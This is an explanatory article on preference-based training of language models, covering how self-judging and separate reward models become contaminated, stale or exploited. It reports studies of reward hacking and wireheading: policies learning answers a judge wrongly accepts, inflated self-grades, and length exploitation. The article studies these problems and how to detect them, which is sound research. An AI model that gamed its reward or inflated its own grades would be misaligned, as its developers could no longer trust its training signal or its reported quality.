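# Self-generated feedback and the corruption of discriminators in preference-based training

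## What a discriminator does in preference training and who labels its data

Preference-based training methods adjust a machine-learning model, usually a language model, using comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Developers use these methods for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the early versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama chat models.

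Human judges are slow and expensive, so a model usually does most of the judging. The judge may be the model being trained or a separate model that keeps learning from labels no person has checked. In either case, the judge's mistakes can enter the data it learns from next. Researchers disagree about how much lasting harm this does and which arrangement of models limits it.

### A pair, a label and a judge

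Suppose a public library trains an assistant to answer its members' questions. A member asks whether she can renew a book that somebody else has reserved. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers. Answer A says no, because the reservation blocks renewal, and adds that the book is due on Friday. Answer B says yes and adds a friendly paragraph on where to find the renewal button. Answer A is correct under this library's rules, and a librarian marks it as better. The prompt, the two answers and the librarian's mark together form a preference pair.

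The label only ranks the two answers in a pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a model can still learn from the comparison when both answers are wrong.

The librarian cannot read every answer the policy writes during training, because there may be tens of thousands. The library therefore needs a discriminator, meaning whatever decides which answer is better when she is not there. It can be a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. It can also be a language model given written instructions for judging, or the policy itself.

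### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a judge picks the first answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning alone. Training searches for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

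loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the library's reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The formula puts the chance of A winning at 0.82. If the librarian marks A, the loss is 0.20 and the model barely changes. If she marks B by mistake, the loss is 1.70 and pushes the gap between the two scores about four and a half times as hard, in the wrong direction. The loss is computed the same way whether the label comes from a careful expert or a careless guess.

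In standard RLHF, a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the policy before this training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from the reference model's.

### How a policy becomes its own discriminator

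A separate reward model turns out to be optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy π and the reference π_ref:

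r(x, y) = β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to one prompt share it, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other:

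loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref). If β = 0.1 and training has made the library's policy three times as likely as the reference to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B, the implicit rewards are 0.11 and −0.07. Used as a discriminator, the policy then assigns a probability of about 0.54 to A being preferred over B.

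The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference, not how likely the answer is. If the reference was ten times more likely to write B than A, the policy in this example still writes B more often, even though it ranks A higher. So a policy can rank answers that it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case, in which a small model had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the model did not generate a single correct cycle.

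A DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the change is larger the more wrongly the implicit reward ranked them. The implicit reward is computed from those same probabilities, so each step that changes what the policy writes also changes how it scores answers. The developer therefore cannot train the policy on a doubtful label without also training the judge on it. With a separate reward model, the developer can train only the policy on that label, because the two models have separate weights and updates.

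A discriminator with separate weights also seems to judge answers somewhat differently. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit model was more often the less accurate of the two when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated, but it did as well or better on mathematics and code. The proposed explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on an answer's exact wording. This dependence matters when a policy's wording shifts during training.

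One model can also fill both roles through prompting. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the policy to grade its own answers. Such a judge is a live judge if it shares the policy's current weights and a frozen judge if its weights stay fixed. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved more when its implicit reward labelled the data than when its prompted verdicts did. Using a separate reward model worked better than either, but training the two internal judges to agree with each other worked better still.

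### Trusted, silver and self-made labels

A trusted label comes from the source that training is meant to satisfy. In the library example, that source is the librarian. In a mathematics exercise it is the answer key, and in a laboratory experiment it is often a reward function that the researchers wrote. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that keeps a separate discriminator, uses the common alternative name "gold labels". In one of its experiments, the gold labels were ratings by GPT-4. A label's source determines whether it is trusted, even when the librarian makes a mistake or a model guesses correctly.

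A silver label is a label that a model makes to supplement a small set of trusted gold labels. In their synthetic tasks, Singhal and colleagues trained the policy on roughly six to eighteen silver labels for each gold one. A silver label is also a self-made label if the model that made it then trains on it. For example, if the library's policy answers the renewal question sixteen times, outputs "no" eleven times, and then trains on "no" as the better answer, that majority vote is a self-made label. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes the limiting case, in which the current policy's own probabilities fix the reward for the next round and no outside information enters the loop.

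Trusted labels are scarce for two reasons, each of which makes the other worse. The first is cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and that buyers often have to discard much of the early data. In fields such as mathematics and coding, they must book annotators weeks ahead.

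The other reason is that the labels go out of date. The discriminator learns most about answers similar to those in its comparisons, and the policy soon writes different ones. Meta collected human comparisons every week for *Llama 2* (2023) because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers from a newer version of the policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pre-training, each with new preference annotations.

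Many teams now buy labels from a stronger model instead. Singhal and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 labels at $60 for one run with a budget of 500 preferences. Teams can afford to repeat this often, but they are assuming the labels are right, so training also reinforces GPT-4's mistakes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, academic comparisons find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

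### Contamination, staleness and exploitation

When a policy's reward rises while its answers get worse, at least three different things could have happened, and they need different fixes. People tend to say in all of these cases that the reward model "broke".

**Contamination** is damage to a discriminator's judgment from training on wrong labels that it or the policy made.

The library's model labels "yes, you can renew it" as the better answer and trains on that label. A week later, it also ranks the wrong answer higher for questions about reserved DVDs, whose answers it used to rank correctly.

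Singhal and colleagues offered this as their main hypothesis for why a policy that judged itself did badly on most of their tasks, but they did not isolate it. There is older evidence that wrong labels in general do harm. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which trains simulated robots with the same Bradley-Terry loss, cites a finding that corrupting 10% of the preference labels can badly degrade performance. Those errors were random flips by a scripted teacher, whereas a model's own errors recur wherever the same misunderstanding applies. When a policy labels a pair by its implicit reward, the label necessarily matches its current ranking, so the DPO step on that pair pushes the two scores further apart even if the ranking is wrong.

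To detect contamination, the library would keep a fixed set of pairs with the librarian's labels and test the discriminator on it before and after each update. A fall in accuracy would suggest contamination but not prove it, because a discriminator that specialises in the policy's newest answers may lose some skill on old ones even when every new label is right. A cleaner test is to train a second copy of the discriminator on the same new pairs, but with the librarian's labels. If only the original loses accuracy, its labels caused the drop.

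**Staleness** is a loss of accuracy in a discriminator that has not changed at all, because the policy has moved.

The reward model learned from one-sentence answers, but the policy now writes five-step instructions. The reward model still ranks pairs of the short answers as accurately as before, but its rankings of the new instructions are little better than chance.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed why more labels on the starting policy's answers do not solve this problem. A reward model can only approximate human judgment, and the approximation that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's answers, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. They rightly measure accuracy by drawing pairs of answers from the current policy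 and counting how often the reward model and the trusted source rank them the same way.

Singhal and colleagues found that a fixed reward model, trained on 50,000 preferences, fell to about 50% on that measure at some points in training. A discriminator that kept receiving gold labels in the same tasks held its accuracy, so the policy had probably not improved to the point where its two answers were too alike for any judge to separate.

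A frozen judge does not have to go stale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers by four other models, then froze it and checked it against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each training run. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This was a favorable setting, though, with a small policy of 1.7 billion parameters.

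**Exploitation**, or reward hacking, is the policy learning to produce answers that the discriminator wrongly accepts.

The reward model gives extra points to answers that open with "According to library policy", so soon every answer opens that way, including the wrong ones.

A discriminator can be exploited even when it is undamaged and up to date. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) showed this without any training. A model wrote up to sixteen programs for each coding problem, a judge picked its favourite, and hidden tests checked the choice. When the judge saw only one program, its pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20, which is ordinary leniency. The excess grew to 0.59 when it chose from sixteen, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Selection alone was enough to exploit the judge's errors, and training applies the same pressure more persistently. *Who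 Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that one judge's acceptance rate for answers to held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 during training, with no detected gain in accuracy under any judge.

Exploitation shows up as a widening gap between the scores of the training judge and those of an independent judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both judges grade the same answers every 20 steps. A judge that is merely lenient raises its whole curve by a constant, which cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. Staleness can also open a gap, so it helps to look at where the errors occur. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the prompts on which the reward favours the trained policy's answer over the starting model's, and tests whether failures are more common there than overall. If they are, the policy is earning reward for its failures. A judge that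 had only gone stale would err on random answers too, and would underrate good answers about as often as it overrated bad ones.

### Four arrangements

The three problems trade off against one another. A frozen reward model cannot be contaminated, because it receives no new labels, but it can go stale. A policy that judges itself cannot go stale in the same sense, because its weights change at every training step, but those same updates let each wrong label affect its judgments. Two intermediate arrangements keep training a separate discriminator and differ only in the data they train it on. Singhal and colleagues use only gold labels. A method by Lang, Huang and Li, which Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, samples new answers from the policy, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. Exploitation is possible in all four arrangements.

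| Arrangement | What updates the policy | What updates the discriminator after the start | Main risk besides exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Its scores or silver labels | Nothing | Staleness |
| Separate discriminator, trusted labels (Singhal and colleagues) | Silver labels and the new trusted labels | New trusted labels only | Staleness between batches |
| Separate discriminator, silver labels (Lang, Huang and Li) | The discriminator's scores or silver labels | Silver labels on the policy's new answers | Contamination |
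| One model in both roles (Yuan and colleagues) | Self-made labels, plus any trusted ones | The same labels, through the same weights | Contamination |

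## The case for one model that judges its own answers

Yuan and colleagues argued for merging the policy and the judge because a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does. The amount of human preference data and the quality of human judgment already limit a reward model, and freezing it adds another limit. The frozen model's errors stay in place, and the policy learns from them throughout training.

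The case for a single model relies on transfer between skills. Grading is an instruction-following task in which the model reads a question, an answer and some criteria, then writes a justification and a score. A policy that gets better at following instructions should therefore get better at grading too. Better grading produces better preference pairs, which improve the policy in the next round. Shared weights let a wrong label damage the judge, but on this view they also let the judge benefit from everything else the policy learns. A developer who separates the two models to prevent the damage would lose that benefit.

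The self-judging policies of Singhal and colleagues did badly on most of their tasks, but a larger outside judge does not always help much either. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters under several judges, the largest with 30 billion. On four benchmarks, the small model did nearly as well when it judged itself as when the larger models judged it.

### Two rounds of self-made labels

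Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. They began with 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, each paired with an answer that people had ranked highest.

The model also needed examples of grading. Open Assistant has none, but many of its prompts have several answers ranked by people. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 instructions graded these answers out of five, with a short justification for each. The researchers kept only the gradings whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had, which left 1,630 for training and 541 for testing.

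Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later model came from the same four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model grades each answer three times, adding up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

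M1 labelled 3,964 pairs in this way to train M2, and M2 labelled 6,942 to train M3. The paper counts M1 as the first of three iterations, so only two of them used self-made labels. The judge stays fixed while it labels a batch, and the model trained on that batch judges the next one.

| Model | What its training added | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Mean answer length (characters) |
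|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 instructions | 65.1% | – | – |
| M1 | 1,630 human-checked gradings | 78.7% | 9.94% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 80.4% | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 81.7% | 20.44% | 2,552 |

Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the model's scores rank in the same order as people did. The win rate is the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Both figures rise in every round, as the argument predicts. GPT-4 also preferred M3's answer to M2's on 47.7% of 256 test prompts, and M2's on 12.5%. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend.

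The contrast between better and worse answers seems to have been essential. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without pairing them with weaker ones, and the resulting model was no better than the baseline.

### Where the gain in judging came from

Agreement with people rose by 16.6 points in total, and 13.6 of those came with M1, before the model had made any preference labels for itself. A model wrote the gradings used to train M1, but they were filtered using human rankings. The two rounds of training on self-made labels added the other 3.0 points. The 541 test gradings make up roughly 500 pairs, and with that many pairs a score near 80% has a standard error of almost two points. Using the same pairs every round removes some of that noise, and the rank correlation with people also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35, so this small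 improvement is probably real.

It is less clear what the model learned from the human-checked gradings. Models trained without them often ignored the required format and mostly gave scores of 4, so the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs and the second 429. These models still improved on the baseline but fell far behind the main series. Changing the wording of the grading prompt also lowered the baseline's agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%. Some of the 13.6-point gain may therefore reflect learning to use the scale rather than learning to tell good answers from bad ones. The model needed outside data for either kind of learning.

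A more serious gap is that all the agreement figures come from a fixed set of human-written answers. The experiment did not measure how well the judge ranked the answers by M1 and M2 that it had to rank in training. Staleness and exploitation would show up first on those model-written answers.

Mean answer length more than doubled between M1 and M3, which gives some reason to suspect a problem because language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. This tendency applies both to GPT-4, which decided the win rates, and to the model that graded itself. Yuan and colleagues noted the growth in length and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup.

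*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* later replicated the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct and also reported a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers. Over three rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%, while answers grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871. Nearly all of the apparent gain in that run therefore came from longer answers. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak a judge, but the result casts doubt on the original win rates.

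Mathematics has been difficult for the method too. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 57.1% after the seed training and then 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8%. A handful of problems on two small competition sets account for the whole fall, so it is weak evidence of decay. Accuracy reached 60.6% when the model compared individual reasoning steps instead of grading whole solutions, though most of that lead comes from the same two sets. Here too, the model first learned to judge from outside sources. Its seed examples were comparisons on which OpenAI's o1 agreed with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a large set of labels for single steps in mathematical solutions.

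### Training the judge on its own verdicts

In the original method, DPO trains the model only on answers, so any improvement in grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes a version that also trains the grading. The same model writes answers, grades them, and then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own gradings to pick the more accurate one.

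The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the gradings from the earlier study. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and graded each one eleven times. The meta-judge then took the answer whose scores varied most and compared its gradings two at a time, in both orders. A Bradley-Terry fit converted the wins into a rating for each grading, and the top- and bottom-rated gradings formed a preference pair. The researchers trained the model with DPO on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

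The researchers also added a rule to discourage long answers. They treated all answers in the top band of scores as equally good and chose the shortest as the preferred answer. From the bottom band, they chose the longest as the rejected answer. Mean length stayed near 2,000 characters for four rounds, although they had to widen the bands as training went on.

Two comparisons on AlpacaEval support the case for a single model. Training with a meta-judge raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, while self-rewarding with the same kind of length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. In the first round, the policy reached 27.9% when it judged its own answers and 24.6% when a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters judged them, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

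The results for the judge are weaker. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the first round and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after the four rounds, so it ended about where it began. The paper's explanation is that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. This is plausible, because agreement with GPT-4 on model-written answers rose. But on pairs that each judge selected for itself, the versions with and without a meta-judge finished nearly level, at 64.5% and 64.4%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked consistently, the version with a meta-judge finished ahead, 57.4% to 53.0%, a difference of seven or eight pairs.

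The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after a single round of training. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to separate a good answer from a very good one. The researchers trained the grading skill only in the first two rounds, and they attribute the lack of further progress to the meta-judge's preference for whichever grading came first.

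Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, found one way that scores inflate. They trained a judge that marks an answer YES or NO on each criterion and explains why. A copy of the same weights, refreshed at every step, audits the explanation, and its audit score is the judge's only reward. When the auditor also replied in YES and NO, training made YES more likely in both roles at once, so rewards rose without a gain in accuracy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes the general problem, which is that a model rewarded with its own grade always does best by awarding full marks. Liu and colleagues removed most of this shortcut by having the auditor give a number from 0 to 4 instead of YES or NO.

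Accuracy on human-checked examples then rose by 12.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 5.2 and 3.9 points for two others. The live auditor also worked better than a frozen copy and an outside auditor with 27 billion parameters. The comparison with the frozen copy is the most direct evidence for the transfer argument, because both auditors started from the same weights and only the live one was updated.

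The improvement had a limit, though. Late in training the judge's accuracy on familiar criteria kept rising while the auditor's scores drifted away from the human-verified ones. To catch this, Liu and colleagues track an index on 100 human-checked prompts:

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

A is the judge's accuracy and e is the auditor's average error as a fraction of its scale. The error counts double because training depends on differences between two audit scores, and either score can be wrong. This design never uses trusted labels in the reward, but it does use them to decide when to stop training.

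### Two verdicts from the same weights

A policy trained with DPO can judge answers in two ways, through its prompted verdict and through its implicit reward. If self-rewarding improved the model's judgment in general, the two should agree more often as training continues. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that in Mistral-7B they favored different answers on 48% to 52% of pairs in each of three rounds, about the rate expected by chance.

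The conflict was almost as common on pairs the model had just trained on. On those pairs, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the training labels, which the prompted judge had assigned one round earlier, so the current judge disagreed with the earlier one about half the time. A single unreliable judge could produce this much disagreement. On RewardBench, a public test with known preferred answers, the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time, and a judge that picks at random will disagree with any other judge on about half the pairs. The implicit reward did better on the same test.

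The proposed remedy, consistency training, makes each judge learn from the other. Let P be the probability that the implicit reward gives to its preferred answer, and Q the same for the prompted judge, averaged over two prompts and both answer orders. In simplified form, the loss is:

loss = [judges agree]·L_DPO + α·L_consistency

L_consistency = [P > τ]·(KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)) + [Q > τ]·(KL(P‖Q) + H(P))

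Square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. When one judge's confidence exceeds the threshold τ, set at 0.7, the KL term pulls the other judge's probabilities towards those of the confident judge. The entropy term H penalises uncertain judgements, so the judges cannot reach agreement by both assigning 50-50 probabilities. DPO trains only on pairs where the judges currently agree.

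After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding ended at 10.7%, and training with an outside 8-billion-parameter reward model ended at 15.9%. In the final round, removing the consistency loss lowered the win rate by 2.2 points, and not selecting pairs by agreement lowered it by 2.5. The effects are probably larger than these tests show, because every test started from a model that two full rounds had already improved.

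The two judges can agree and both be wrong. If the library's prompted judge strongly favors answers that wrongly say members can renew reserved books, the consistency loss trains the implicit reward to make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes did not dominate in this experiment. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels became more accurate over the rounds on pairs where both judges agreed, whereas under plain self-rewarding they became less accurate. This accuracy was measured on RewardBench, a fixed test set, so the accuracy of the labels on the policy's own new answers remains unknown.

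### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a mathematical account of why repeated rounds might help. The reward it analyses is not a prompted verdict. It is the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer:

r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x)

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives a simple update:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

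Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales them, so likely answers become more likely. Suppose the library's model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.40. With β = 1, the probability of "no" rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two, and 0.96 after three.

A real model learns this update from a finite sample of n answer pairs per round and can miss it. The proof therefore tracks how spread out the model's beliefs are, using the policy condition number:

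κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t(y*_t|x) ]

Here y*_t is the model's own most likely answer to prompt x, and the average is over prompts. A value of 1 means complete certainty. If the starting value κ_0 is large compared with n, there are cases in which no single round can work reliably, meaning that on a substantial share of prompts the model's most likely answer will still have a probability of at most one half.

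Several rounds can overcome a bad start, given four assumptions. The set of models that training can reach must contain the exact solution. The favourite answer's probability must stay above some c > 0 for every prompt and in every round. Its log-probability must exceed that of the runner-up by at least γ > 0. And β must be at most of order 1/√n. Then, with high probability, the model after T rounds satisfies the following bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

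P[ π_T(y*_T|x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the model does not yet put nearly all its probability on its most likely answer. The κ_0 term, which represents the effect of the bad start, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while the other term shrinks only as the sample grows. This fits the usual experimental pattern of quick early gains followed by a plateau.

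The assumptions are demanding. Both c and γ cover every round, so they restrict all of training, not just its starting point. For long answers, c is also tiny. If a model gives each word-piece of a 100-piece answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Even if γδ = 1 and we ignore the hidden factors, the bound guarantees nothing until n passes roughly 38,000 pairs per round. The proofs cover finite sets of models and a simple linear class, but not the transformer networks that language models use.

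The result's main limitation is that it doesn't take correctness into account. If the library's model starts with a probability of 0.60 on "yes", it satisfies the theorem by becoming certain of "yes". Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right but the model doesn't give it consistently. When that answer is wrong, sharpening makes contamination permanent, and majority-vote rewards, which also favour a model's most common answer, can end in collapse. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the experiments with Llama 2 70B, because a prompted judge can give a low grade to the answer the model is most likely to write.

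### Trusted checks in newer systems

Several recent designs keep the single model but no longer let it decide everything. In *URPO* (2025), one model is both "player" and "referee". It earns its reward as a referee by matching known rankings, and rule-based checks mark its answers to reasoning problems. Its own scores serve as the reward only for open-ended questions. The method in *AudioRSI* (2026), for models that reason about sound, adds the two signals together:

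R_total = R_outcome + α·R_self-critique

The reward has two terms. The first is an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer. The second comes from a copy of the policy, which compares lines of reasoning that have the same outcome reward.

The software agents in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) judge themselves in an even narrower role. The policy compares two attempts at a programming task only after both have passed all the tests, and it picks the one that shows better debugging and editing. A mistaken verdict can therefore reward clumsier work but not a failing patch. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of the policy's verdicts with those of Kimi K2.5, an outside model. Agreement, measured by an average F1 score on which 1 is perfect, mostly stayed between 0.6 and 0.7. It fell somewhat towards the end, while the agents' performance was still improving.

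## The case for a separate discriminator trained only on trusted labels

The newer single-model systems use trusted checks to limit the model's evaluation of itself. In May 2024, Singhal and colleagues proposed a stricter method, D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO), in which the policy learns from silver labels but the discriminator never does. A wrong silver label can still make the policy's answers worse, but it cannot change the discriminator that labels the next batch.

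The method assumes that a model needs fewer examples to recognise a good answer than to write one. Suppose a librarian picks the better answer in each of fifty pairs about renewing reserved books. A reward model may learn from these pairs that "no, the reservation blocks renewal" is better than a friendly "yes", while training the policy directly on them barely changes what it writes. The reward model can then label thousands of new pairs without the librarian, and the policy can learn from all of them.

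### The training loop

Both models start from the same 1,600 trusted pairs. The discriminator, normally a reward model, learns from them with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy learns from them with DPO. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator scores both answers, and the higher score decides the silver label.
3. DPO trains the policy on the pair.
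4. After a set number of pairs, the trusted source labels a few of them, usually those with the closest scores (random choice worked about as well).
5. The discriminator trains on these trusted labels and no others. The policy trains on them too.
6. The algorithm empties its pool of pairs and returns to step 1.

A silver label records only which score was higher. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 produce the same label as scores of 1.1 and 1.0, so policy training gives the same weight to a near-guess as to a confident judgment.

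The trusted source labeled only one pair for every 16 or 32 that the discriminator labeled during training, depending on the task. The code that Singhal, Lambert and colleagues released defaults to 16 trusted labels for every 256 pairs and trains the reward model on each trusted batch four times.

### Tasks with a known right answer

Four of the tasks use a formula as the trusted source, so the researchers could check any label the discriminator made. The policies were small models from Meta's 2022 OPT family, OPT-125m (125 million parameters) and OPT-1.3b (1.3 billion).

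| Task | What the trusted reward measures | Policy | Trusted labels bought during training | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Different nouns in a 50-token answer | OPT-125m | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Word Collector | How many of 30 listed words appear in a 50-word answer | OPT-125m | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Log-probability under OPT-1.3b minus log-probability under OPT-125m | OPT-125m | 2,000 | 64,000 |
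| Math Expressions | Minus the number of edits needed to correct the written working | OPT-1.3b | 2,000 | 32,000 |

These rewards have little to do with useful answers. In one example from Unique Nouns, the prompt asks for a time-tracking app, and the policy earns 40 points for a meaningless string of nouns. The tasks test how the training methods behave. A more realistic test used chat models based on Llama-2-7B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the trusted source was either GPT-4 or Eurus, an existing reward model.

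### How the frozen reward model fell behind

Singhal and colleagues first gave the older methods a large data advantage, with 50,000 trusted labels on the starting policy's answers. They compared plain DPO, which uses no discriminator, with two methods that learn from a frozen reward model. One used PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and the other turned the reward model's scores into silver labels for DPO.

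| Method with 50,000 trusted labels | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| Frozen reward model, PPO | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Frozen reward model, DPO | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Even a frozen discriminator was much better than none on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions, but it hardly helped on Word Collector. On that task, a policy trained only on 5,600 trusted labels, most of them collected during training, reached 16.2. That is about twice the frozen discriminator's result with roughly a ninth of the labels, so labels on the policy's current answers were far more useful than labels on its old ones.

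The frozen reward model's accuracy on the current policy's answers fell to about 50% at some points. The drop was largest on Word Collector and Math Expressions.

This fall in accuracy mixes two problems, exploitation and staleness. The policy was learning from the same frozen model, so training pushed it towards answers that the model overrated, which could account for some of the loss. A second comparison separates the two problems better. In D2PO runs, the policy learned from an updated discriminator, and its answers were also scored with the starting reward model. Although the starting model no longer guided the policy, it was still often less accurate than the updated discriminator, which stayed above chance and in some cases improved. Most of that gap is probably due to staleness. In the chat test with Eurus, updating also helped early in training, but by less.

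*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a reason to care about accuracy on the policy's own answers. It compares how well reward models rank a standard dataset with how well they rank the policy's outputs. Those that did well only on the dataset trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. However, accuracy alone did not predict how much the true reward would rise, because how widely a reward model spread its scores also mattered. D2PO ignores the size of the scores, so spread may matter less there.

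Staleness can also be reduced without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues keep the old trusted labels and retrain the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat. The method requires the starting policy's probability for every old answer, and it cannot supply comparisons that nobody made. If the librarian marked only one-sentence answers, reweighting them will not teach the reward model how she judges five-step instructions.

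The frozen judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* needed no treatment for staleness, even as the policy's answers grew longer.

### What the silver labels added

To test whether silver labels help, Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with a policy trained only on the same trusted labels. On average over three runs, D2PO reached a higher reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, and it reached peak reward sooner on Unique Nouns. It had no clear advantage on Math Expressions.

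The paper's main example of the saving contains an error. It gives D2PO a reward of about 35 on Word Collector after 100 trusted labels, where the policy without silver labels needed 300. But the maximum reward on Word Collector is 30, and the best run without silver labels scored 16.2 after all 4,000 labels. The figure probably belongs to Unique Nouns, where sample answers score as high as 40. If so, the threefold saving comes from the task the researchers describe as easiest to optimise.

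A cheaper alternative would be to train on each trusted label several times. The researchers tried this on Word Collector:

| Times the policy trained on each trusted label | Total policy updates, counted in pairs | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

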